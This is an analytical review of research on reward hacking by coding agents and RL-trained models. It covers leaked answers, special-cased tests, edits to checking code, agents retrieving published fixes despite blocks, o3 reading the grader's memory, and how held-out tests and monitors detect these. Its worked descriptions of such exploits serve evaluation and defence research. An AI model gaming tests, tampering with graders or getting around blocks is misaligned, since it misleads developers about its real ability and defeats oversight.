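Ma and colleagues argue that this behaviour is not reward hacking. In most accounts of reward hacking, an agent exploits a score that is wrong or that leaks information. These tests were accurate, and a correct library would pass all 222 of them. The agents could not read the tests' source code, and their instructions never made passing the tests the goal. The researchers call the behaviour "building to the test". In their view, the agents satisfied an accurate check and neglected the part of the task that it did not cover.

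This behaviour differs from copying and special-casing. The code in the demos sorted rows and resized columns, and it would have worked on inputs that the tests never tried, but the agents had put it in the wrong place. The researchers are right that this isn't reward hacking if the term requires a faulty or leaky test. But if the term means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, a perfect score for a library that nobody can use seems to qualify. An accurate test can still be incomplete, and these tests could not check the requirement that the code be reusable.

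For the same reason, hiding the source of the tests did not help. Hiding the source prevents an agent from copying expected results out of a test file, but the agents learned which behaviour counted from the test names and results, and they could infer from the setup that only the demo would run. A test that removed the demo's own code, or a separate application that used the library, would have addressed the problem directly.

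The comparison with the runs that had no tests is less clean than it looks in the table. Those agents delivered no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library. These demos called the library wherever they could, so the kind of bypass found in the other runs could hardly occur. One of these libraries also lacked its own code for arrow-key navigation, although the audit did not count this as a missing feature. The scores also depend on the demos. An early version of one demo supplied navigation that its library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148.

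The conditions also differed in more than access to the tests. Agents with the tests received a browsable gallery of the original components, and they worked much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. Some of the increase in scores may therefore come from the gallery or from the additional work that the feedback made possible. Because the study covers only one task and two agents, it shows that this kind of failure can occur even when the tests are accurate, but not how common it is.

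### From a verdict to a test name

A larger study shows how much even a little of this feedback can contribute to honest repairs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests, each chain taken from the history of a real software project. For each request, the agent had to build on the code it had already written. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but in the basic condition the agents never learned the results. On average they completed 51 per cent of the chains.

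The researchers then told agents when a request had failed and let them try once to repair it. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also given the name of the failing test. Because the agents had a specification for each request, they could use the name to find a requirement they had missed.

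With the bare message after every failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 per cent, with gains of 1 to 22 points across the agents. But the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

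## What does a policy learn when it is trained with the answer within reach?

Testing whether a readable reference teaches a policy to copy requires leaving the reference in place during training and removing it afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this with their leaked answers. They also trained models against a grader with a flaw that a policy could exploit without reading anything, so the study shows whether cheating depends on access to the answer.

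### A leaked answer and a careless grader

The mathematics experiments used 24,379 training problems. In one version, the leaked answer replaced the problem number, so a question whose answer was 48 began with "48." In the other, the prompt contained no answer, but the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The grader had the answer key in both versions, and the researchers told every model to solve the problems itself without cheating.

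The code experiments used 896 training problems, with the same two kinds of flaw built in. In one, the prompt contained a labelled solution, along with a request not to use it and to admit any cheating. In the other, the grader gave full marks to any program that contained the keyword `else`, whether or not it worked.

Models learned to exploit both flaws and received more reward than matching models trained without the flaws. The difference in reward is partly a result of the experimental design, because the researchers continued each flawed run until its reward exceeded the clean run's. The study therefore shows that models can learn these exploits, but not how often they would in ordinary training.

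A model that earns a higher reward may be copying the leaked number or only using it to check its work. To find out which, the researchers replaced the correct number with a wrong one, which a copying policy would repeat. A policy that solves the problem should still reach the right answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers failed this test, and it also failed when the researchers removed the number. One coding task was to rearrange a number's digits into the next larger number. With a wrong solution in its prompt, the model described the task correctly in its reasoning but submitted a program that checks whether a number describes its own digits.

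The models' written reasoning often concealed the copying. In a puzzle about a chess knight that earns and spends carrots, a model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded the answer was 0, the number leaked at the front of the question. When the researchers cut such reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, the copying model could often give the leaked number from the start, before doing the calculation.

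Models trained with the careless grader had no number to copy and made their answers negative instead. In one response, the model arrived at 22 but submitted −22. Under the `else` flaw, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing reasoning before its programs.

The policy could therefore find an exploit without access to the answer, but having access affected which exploit it found. Copying the leaked answer also earned reward under a sound grader, which accepted only correct answers, so repairing the grader would have stopped the minus signs but not the copying.

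In a further experiment, the researchers added the answer to only about 25 per cent of the mathematics problems, all from one source of olympiad questions. The model still learned to use the answer where it appeared. This is closer to what a developer might face after combining several datasets without noticing that one contains its own answers.

### Printed examples and an unseen test function

Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with two other flaws, to collect the data for their simulator of reward hacking. In both settings the reward was

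r = 0.5 × [the program compiles] + 3 × [it passes the full tests or the weaker check]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the first setting, which covered 950 problems, the weaker check ran only the examples printed in the problem. If the Roman-numeral task printed the results for 4 and 60, a two-line table would earn 3.5, the same as a complete program. A program that only adds symbols together would write IIII for 4, fail both checks and earn 0.5.

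In the second setting, which covered 992 problems, the prompt gave the policy only the name of the test function, not its code. If the policy wrote its own function with that name, the weaker check ran the policy's version, so a function that tested almost nothing earned full marks. This test tampering required the policy to know the function's name and guess how the grader would use it, but not to read any expected results.

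When examples were printed, the models learned to special-case them. One program that was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Such obvious lookup tables were rare at first. Among the attempts that passed only the printed examples, ordinary wrong programs were much more common, but the tables eventually dominated training. This fits the simplified model of copying and solving. The fitted simulator also suggests that reinforcing a table on one problem makes tables more likely on others, even though each problem needs different values.

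The comparison between the two settings is limited. With printed examples, the instructions were to write "the most minimalist" code and to pass the examples shown, so a model could reasonably conclude that the developer wanted a short lookup table. In this setting, the researchers also counted a program as a hack only if it passed every printed example and failed every hidden test. A table that returned "false" by default might pass some hidden tests by luck and not be counted. They ran 20 training runs with printed examples and 305 with the unseen function, and did not compare the two for the effect of visibility. The results support Wang and colleagues' finding that different kinds of access lead to different exploits, but do not show which kind makes hacking start sooner.

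### Training on one exploit and testing for another

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a habit of cheating carries over to new tasks. The training task is an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine all of a few given numbers to reach a target. The policy can read and edit two files, one for its solution and one containing the code that checks that solution.

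The checking code contains no answer, so reading it does not help the policy solve the puzzle. To cheat, the policy has to edit the puzzle or the code. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model failed to find a solution, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another replaced the checking code with a line that always reported success. The researchers measured cheating exactly by checking each answer against the original puzzle, and they did not use the result in the training reward.

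Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning with access to the answer, only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the game.

The results changed when the researchers first trained the models on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stage known as **supervised fine-tuning**. They kept the 15,599 examples that passed the editable check, including about 1.2 per cent that passed because o4-mini had cheated. After this stage the models still cheated on almost no puzzles, but reinforcement learning then made cheating common in several models where it had not been before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B almost never did, despite training on the same examples.

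When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of puzzles, even though it could still edit the checking code throughout the run. For this model, seeing a few demonstrations of the exploit mattered more than having access to it.

The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, showing up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A judge model looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed result to satisfy them. The hacking rate is the share of such programs among those that passed the visible tests.

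Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 4 per cent before any of this training to 41 per cent after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rates also rose after supervised fine-tuning, but most of Qwen3-8B's increase came during reinforcement learning, when its rate went from 3 to 17 per cent. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were between 10 and 14 per cent.

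Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the checking code in training, but on HumanEval the trained models switched to special-casing the visible tests. For example, one program was supposed to add up a list of numbers after squaring or cubing some of them. Instead, it returned 6 for one visible list, 14 for the other and 0 for everything else. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique.

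This interpretation is plausible, but the change is hard to judge because the rate can rise either when a model special-cases more often or when it solves fewer problems honestly. A model that special-cases 3 problems and solves 97 has a rate of 3 per cent. If it later special-cases the same 3 problems but solves only 5, the rate is 37.5 per cent. The judge was also imperfect, though it agreed reasonably well with human labels. And the HumanEval task closely resembled the training task, with the same two-file format and the same message that only passing the test would earn a reward.

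Another experiment gives better evidence that the reward for cheating contributed to the change. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again but subtracted up to 0.75 from the reward whenever it cheated at the arithmetic game. With the largest penalty, its hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCode, although the exploit on those tasks was a different one. The HumanEval rate was still well above the model's original 3 per cent, so the penalty did not undo the whole change.

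### Training on problems with a published fix

In these experiments, the researchers placed the flaw in the training task themselves. In larger training runs on real software projects, developers usually try to hide the reference, but a coding agent may still find it. When a task comes from an old bug report, the project's public website often contains the fix. Whether the agent can read the reference then depends partly on what it has learned to look for.

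The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening during training. The Qwen team had closed the known routes to the fix by removing later versions of each project, and the links to its online source, from the agent's copy. Late in reinforcement learning, the agent began to restore the links or download the project's history by other means. The team attributes these new attempts to the model's growing ability.

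The agent needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team left it connected but blocked any action that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for downloading from the network. They also told the agent that the action was prohibited. In a training run without this block, the agent learned several ways to retrieve the fix. In the run with the block, a manual inspection found that the behaviour had effectively disappeared. Performance continued to improve in that run, and the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps. The report gives no rate of retrieval for either run, so it establishes that the agent learned the behaviour but not how much of its score depended on it.

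The team had also removed very easy tasks from the training data because they offer little to learn from. The tasks that remained were those where a retrieved fix has the largest advantage over an honest attempt.

*The Verification Horizon*, a later paper from the Qwen team, contains the missing numbers for another of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo. The researchers reviewed the model's attempts at training tasks before and after closing the known leaks, and compared how often attempts with each type of suspicious behaviour passed the tests.

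| Behaviour | Share of attempts (per cent) | Passed the tests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Tailoring the code to the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7 | 47.3 |
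| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3 | 41.5 |

Copying a published solution was rare but unusually successful. Overfitting to the visible tests was seven times as common, but those attempts passed less often than average, perhaps because the visible tests were only part of what the grader checked. These figures are correlations. If agents overfit mainly when a problem is hard, those attempts will have a low pass rate even if overfitting helps. If agents also copied mainly on harder problems, the above-average pass rate for copying is more striking.

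The researchers next trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor. The monitor examined the full record of actions in each attempt and reduced the reward if it found suspicious ones, such as opening the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

On three benchmarks of real bug reports, the model trained without the monitor passed 28.6 per cent of tasks with the help of a flagged shortcut and 40.2 per cent without one. The model trained with the monitor passed 0.6 per cent with a flagged shortcut and 60.5 per cent without one. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more, because it passed about 69 per cent of tasks rather than 61, even though its share of clean successes was 20 points lower.

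The training curves show the same problem developing over time. Without the monitor, the total pass rate stayed high late in training while the clean rate dropped sharply. But the paper used the same kind of monitor both to discourage shortcuts and to count them, so a new shortcut it missed would have been counted as a clean success.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, found similar behaviour when it trained its model GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded published solutions and searched its computer for hidden evaluation files. In some attempts it found secret test cases and fed them into a script that produced its solution. An agent that does this makes a hidden reference visible during the attempt, so where the developer puts the file does not alone determine what the policy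 can read.

GLM-5.2 tried such exploits more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Greater ability may be part of the reason, but the training also changed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the developer replaced its training algorithm because GLM-5.2's tasks ran for so long. The earlier models learned from comparisons within a group of attempts, whereas GLM-5.2 learned from a second model's estimate of how well each attempt should do. So GLM-5.2's hacking did not depend on group comparison, which many developers use.

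Zhipu AI responded with a two-stage filter. Simple rules flagged suspicious actions, and a judge model then decided whether they were attempts to cheat. The filter blocked the offending action but let the run continue, so the policy could still earn a reward by solving the task. The Qwen team's monitor instead let the agent read the solution and then lowered its reward. Blocking prevents the policy from earning a reward for a copied answer, but it may not teach the policy to stop looking for one.

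The released GLM-5.2 has no such filter unless a user adds one. Roth and colleagues gave it command-line tasks with a planted folder of tests and solutions. In one setting, it read the tests in 5 of 88 completed runs and the solution in 3. In another setting, the researchers told it not to read the folder's contents. In one of those runs, it had already executed the files and reasoned, "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." These results cannot show whether the model learned this behavior during reinforcement learning, because the researchers did not test a version from before that training.

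Two other developers report the same pattern in less detail. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied working code from leftover build files and from a project's history during training. The team deleted those copies and restored the original test files before grading. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's habit of retrieving published fixes. Its developers added examples of good conduct at an earlier training stage, prepared the environments more carefully, and told the agent not to look for existing solutions. Each team applied several measures together or did not publish a comparison, so the reports do not show which measure mattered most.

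For the next model in the GLM series, Z.ai also changed how it built graders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company built each grader without access to the task's reference solution, then used it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected unfinished work. Unlike the filter on GLM-5.2, this method doesn't limit what the policy can obtain, so a policy could still copy a published solution, and the grader would correctly accept it.

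### Does the habit carry over when there is nothing to read?

A policy trained with a readable reference cannot copy on a task that has none, but the training might still have made it worse at solving problems or more inclined to look for other shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about ability. When they removed the leaked number, the model that had learned to copy it failed. The model may have lost some of its skill, or it may have gained none while copying earned the reward. In either case, the high training reward did not reflect an ability to solve new problems. The researchers did not test whether the model looked for a different exploit once the number was gone.

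Khalifa and colleagues found that some models produced fewer honest solutions as training went on, but those models could still edit the checking code. The models may still have been able to solve the puzzles honestly but stopped doing so. The Qwen team's figures have the same ambiguity. When an agent retrieves a fix for a problem it could have solved itself, the monitor counts the result as a hacked success, so the clean rate understates what the agent can do. Running the unmonitored model with every route to the fix closed would have measured how well it could still solve problems itself.

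There is less evidence about whether the inclination to cheat carries over. In the HumanEval experiment, the models used a new exploit on new tasks, but they still had visible tests to special-case. This shows that the habit can move from a check the model can edit to one it can read, but not what happens when neither is available. Deng and colleagues did not test their models outside the training problems, and the production reports describe tasks where the agent could still find a reference or try to.

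One result suggests that the habit can depend on a specific cue. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompt describing the loophole and how to use it. The models cheated in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence, cheating almost disappeared, even though the checking code was still as easy to edit. This technique, called **inoculation prompting**, may work because the model learns to cheat only when the prompt invites it. A leaked answer could act as a similar cue, and copying would then stop when the leak did. But nobody has tested this for leaked answers, and unlike the added sentence, a leak does not come with permission to use it.

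Learning to hack rewards may also change how a model behaves on tasks that do not depend on access to an answer. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. The finding concerns reward hacking as a whole, so we cannot conclude from it that copying from a readable reference would have the same effect as tampering with a test.

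A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy on the same problems and give only one of them access to the answers. Both would then attempt new problems with no readable reference and a flawed grader, such as the one that accepted any negative number. If the policy trained with access to the answers found the flaw more often, it would have learned something more general than copying answers.

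## How well do held-out tests reveal special-casing?

A lookup table fails on inputs it does not contain, so a developer can look for special-casing by comparing a program's results on visible and held-out tests:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The idea of using held-out tests to reveal special-casing predates language models. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) criticised research on automatic bug repair for judging fixes with the same tests used to produce them.

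Suppose the policy can read seven of the ten Roman-numeral tests.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 0 points |
| Table of the seven visible answers | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 100 points |
| General solution that lacks a rule for 9, which only a held-out test needs | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 33 points |
| Program that only adds symbols together | 2 of 7 | 1 of 3 | −5 points |

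The third program contains an honest mistake and still has a large gap. To see why, suppose that honest code passes a share a of the visible tests and b of the held-out tests, and that special-casing passes a further share h of the visible tests. If special-casing earns nothing on the held-out tests, then

gap = (a + h) − b = h + (a − b)

For the table of answers, h is 1, and both a and b are 0. For the program without a rule for 9, h is 0 and a − b is one third. If honest code does at least as well on the visible tests as on the held-out ones, the gap is an upper bound on special-casing. The bound is loose if the held-out tests are much harder than the visible ones.

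### Large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and held-out test scores on 30 large programming tasks. The reference versions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents received a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine features, so a single database query may join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, which the visible tests check separately. A task has on average 59 visible and 93 held-out tests, and its reference version passes them all.

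The researchers ran about 2,000 attempts with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its work, and in two of the three set-ups the program favoured the candidate with the best visible score.

Visible scores were close to the ceiling for every model, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points in all three set-ups. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of attempts exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

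Models that did better on a test of general knowledge had smaller gaps, but they may have been just as inclined to cheat, because a stronger model is also more likely to solve a task honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, where the tasks could not be solved honestly, GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate.

The clearest case of special-casing came from Codex, which was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the input program, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

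Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The outer program discarded it for the table because the table scored better on the visible tests. No training took place, but selecting on visible tests favoured special-casing, as a training reward would.

### How much of the gap is special-casing?

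Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, since the specification already says the features must work together. But their own examples show that an agent can fail to meet a requirement without gaming anything.

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped by a department column, the grouping code could not find the column. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking. When they sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that did not work together were much more common.

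Two other papers distinguish the gap from cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap measures test outcomes rather than observed special-casing or tampering. Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary bugs can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so they used a judge model in their HumanEval experiment.

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set without changing the held-out set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. Memorising the new tests would not have helped with the held-out ones, so the agents probably built better databases because they had feedback on how the features interacted. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were hard to implement even with feedback.

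A gap between visible and held-out scores can also appear without special-casing. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. The visible tests played no part in its development, so it could not have special-cased them. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures came from tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The project's own test suite contained only valid programs.

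Even 14.5 points probably understates the gap that honest work can produce here. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the suite the project used during development, and the compiler passes that whole suite. Without those 150, the compiler's held-out score would be about 66 per cent and its gap about 31 points.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in bug fixes. One system wrote a fix from each bug report, and another wrote a test from the same report. Of the 229 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated test, 21.8 per cent failed the benchmark's hidden tests, although the system writing the fixes had not seen the generated tests. The rate for GPT-4o was 33.0 per cent. Weak tests may explain part of this, since the researchers did not separate bad fixes from bad tests.

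Claude then revised the fixes that had failed. When it could read the generated test, 22 revisions passed it, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. When it could see neither the generated test nor the extra debugging information, 14 revisions passed, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. The failure rates, 64 and 57 per cent, are too close to distinguish with so few cases.

To measure the effect of access, a developer would need to run the same policy on the same tasks with and without access to the visible tests. The gap without access would estimate a − b, and any increase in the gap with access would be better evidence of special-casing. Neither SpecBench nor EvilGenie, the other main benchmark to use held-out tests for this purpose, makes that comparison.

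### Short contest problems

Gabor and colleagues published the first version of EvilGenie in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It contains 154 hard problems from programming contests. An honest solution may fail on nine problems that the researchers call ambiguous, because the tests contradict the problem or accept only one of several valid answers. Besides the held-out tests, the researchers had judge models read each program and used software to detect changes to the test files. People then reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

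| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changing the tests, unambiguous | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, unambiguous | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Special-casing, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Heuristic solution, ambiguous | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

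The three models rarely special-cased when an honest solution could pass, but often did when it might not. These models are now old. The revision added newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a different set-up. It found no clear overall trend over time, although rates fell across successive Anthropic reasoning models.

The held-out tests were poor at detecting special-casing. Across all problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The researchers confirmed 14 reward hacks in total, and the held-out tests missed seven of them.

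Three of the missed hacks failed the visible tests. On two unambiguous problems, for example, Claude special-cased a few tests but not enough to pass them all. The other four missed hacks passed all the visible and held-out tests. In one of these four, Gemini edited the test script even though its solution was correct. Agents also often combine a general method with a few stored answers, and such a program can pass many held-out tests.

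Three of Claude's heuristic solutions to unambiguous problems also passed every held-out test. The contest's test cases covered too few situations, so shortcuts that worked on the visible cases also worked on the held-out ones. The gap is not an upper bound on shortcuts here, because the formula holds only if shortcuts score zero on held-out tests.

Judge models did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses when judging programs from Codex and Claude Code. On the ambiguous ones, it raised two false alarms and had two known misses, mostly in debatable cases. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge, and left the tests out of their experiments with newer models. But people reviewed only the flagged programs and a sample of the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

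Checking for file edits was less useful because most alarms came from Gemini deleting the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

Gabor and colleagues compare their results with Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4. On a private set of coding tasks, the model failed hidden tests 5 per cent of the time, while a classifier flagged 14 per cent of its attempts. The gap fits the finding that held-out tests miss some hacks, but Anthropic gives few details of what its classifier flags.

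### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

Large gaps are common on SpecBench, whereas few programs on EvilGenie pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the held-out tests. EvilGenie withholds a random sample, so the held-out tests are about as hard as the visible ones. An honest program that passes one group will usually pass the other, so a − b in the formula is close to zero. SpecBench's held-out tests are harder by design because they combine features, so a − b can be large even without special-casing.

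Longer programs also leave more room for failures between parts that are tested separately. A contest solution usually has one job, while a database has many parts that must share information. Length also affects which detection method is practical. A judge can read a whole contest solution but would struggle with a 50,000-line compiler, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done worse on larger software projects.

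The benchmarks also define reward hacking differently. SpecBench counts any positive gap as reward hacking, so it would include EvilGenie's four honest failures. In EvilGenie, a person decides by reading the code, and would probably have classified the SpecBench database as an honest but incorrect attempt. EvilGenie's hacking rates therefore come closer to measuring special-casing, while SpecBench's gaps come closer to measuring how much visible scores overstate a program's quality.

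### What a held-out set must contain

To detect memorised answers, the held-out set needs new inputs for the same features as the visible tests, at about the same difficulty. It also needs tests that combine those features, to detect incomplete work. Reporting the scores on these two kinds of test separately would help distinguish memorised answers from incomplete work, which SpecBench's single gap mixes together.

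| Program | Visible tests | New inputs, same features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Features that work only separately | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| General solution | Passes | Passes | Passes |

New inputs must also vary anything a shortcut could treat as constant. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. When a user's notes move from one book record to another, the program must preserve any notes that conflict and report how many there were. The benchmark's hidden test contained one conflict, and GPT-5.6 passed it with a program that always reported 1. A test with two conflicts would have caught this. The task description mentioned "one failure", so the model could have chosen the constant without seeing the test, and the paper makes no claim about the model's intent.

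In another of their examples, the same model was asked to make a music server store the locations of album artwork. It wrote code to find the image files but never created the database column for their locations. The hidden test checked only that the server found an image called `cover.jpg`. Detecting the missing column required a test that saved a location and read it back, so trying other image names would not have helped.

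Yao and colleagues used AI agents to write new tests aimed at the weaknesses of individual programs. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 programs that had passed five existing benchmarks, 34.4 per cent failed at least one new test. On three of the benchmarks, they also wrote tests without looking at any submitted program, and these caught only 13.4 per cent of the programs that the full audit had rejected. A complete lookup table should be easier to catch this way than these failures, because it fails on almost any new input, but partial shortcuts are harder to anticipate.

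A developer can check a held-out set before using it by running deliberately wrong programs against it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated plausible but incorrect bug fixes and wrote tests to expose them. Their stronger tests rejected 19.78 per cent of the fixes that had passed a popular benchmark. For special-casing, the obvious wrong program is one that looks up the visible answers in a table and returns a default for everything else. If the task has yes-or-no answers, a default of "no" might pass half the held-out tests, which would halve the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates.

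Finally, held-out tests should check only behaviour that the task description states or implies. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, in some cases because hidden tests enforce requirements nobody could reasonably infer. Yao and colleagues describe a task that asked for a setting to show whether a text window is following new entries, but didn't specify the setting's value when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 programs they audited used a different value from the reference solution and failed a test that the researchers' method had generated. In a held-out set, such a test would widen the gap for all 30 programs even if none of them used special-casing.

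## Do references that are meant to be hidden stay hidden?

A held-out test is useful only as long as the policy cannot reach it, but "hidden" describes only what the developer intended.

How a developer can close a leak depends on where the reference is. It may be in the model's **weights**, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Weights can hold text from **pretraining**, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of documents.

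| Where the reference sits | What it could be for the Roman-numeral task | What would close the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Working files or their history | A finished `roman` in a later saved version of the project | Deleting later versions and stray files before the agent starts |
| Memory of a running program | The value IV, which the grader computes before it calls `roman(4)` | Running the grader separately from the submitted program |
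| Public web | The project's published code | Restricting network access |
| The model's own weights | A copy of `roman` that the model saw in pretraining | Nothing in the environment; only new or private tasks help |

### Four documented leaks

In the SWE-bench benchmarks, which use old bug reports, the agent works in a container, a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs. If the builders restore the old files but keep the project's full version history, the agent can find the later change that fixed the bug. A 2025 note on cheating in evaluations by NIST, the US standards agency, described agents finding such later code in SWE-bench Verified. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin at the AI developer Poolside, reports the same leak in SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. The researchers became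 suspicious when a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped to about 64 per cent over a weekend of training while its other scores did not.

Agents use the version history in a minority of cases. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 9 per cent of its runs on SWE-bench Pro. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the company Datacurve, which attributes 18 to 25 per cent of Claude Opus's passes on that benchmark to the history. The first figure is a share of all runs and the second a share of passes, so they can't be compared directly. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers, but this does not close the leak for everyone who already has the benchmark. Cursor, for example, was using copies from before the repair.

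An agent can also learn from its container that a fix exists, even when the container doesn't include the fix. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, using the copy installed on its computer. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution instead of working one out.

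*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a case where the reference leaked from a running program. OpenAI's o3 had to write a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, and make it as fast as possible. The grader computed the correct result, ran o3's program and compared its output with that result. o3's program searched the running grader for the correct result and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

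The program o3 submitted, not o3 itself, read this answer during grading. It could do so only because the grader had already computed the answer in the same running process, so removing answer files from the agent's folder would not have helped. METR gives no separate rate for this exploit. Across all kinds of reward hacking, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's general task suite and far more often on a second suite.

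The public web was the largest source of leaks in Cursor's audit. In 57 per cent of runs, Opus 4.8 found the published fix or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden test files and special-cased a test by writing the expected error message directly into its program.

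Closing this leak is hard because agents have legitimate reasons to go online. After Adams and colleagues removed the later history from their containers, agents looked for the project on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and software package registries. Blocking GitHub also interfered with installing software and running the grader.

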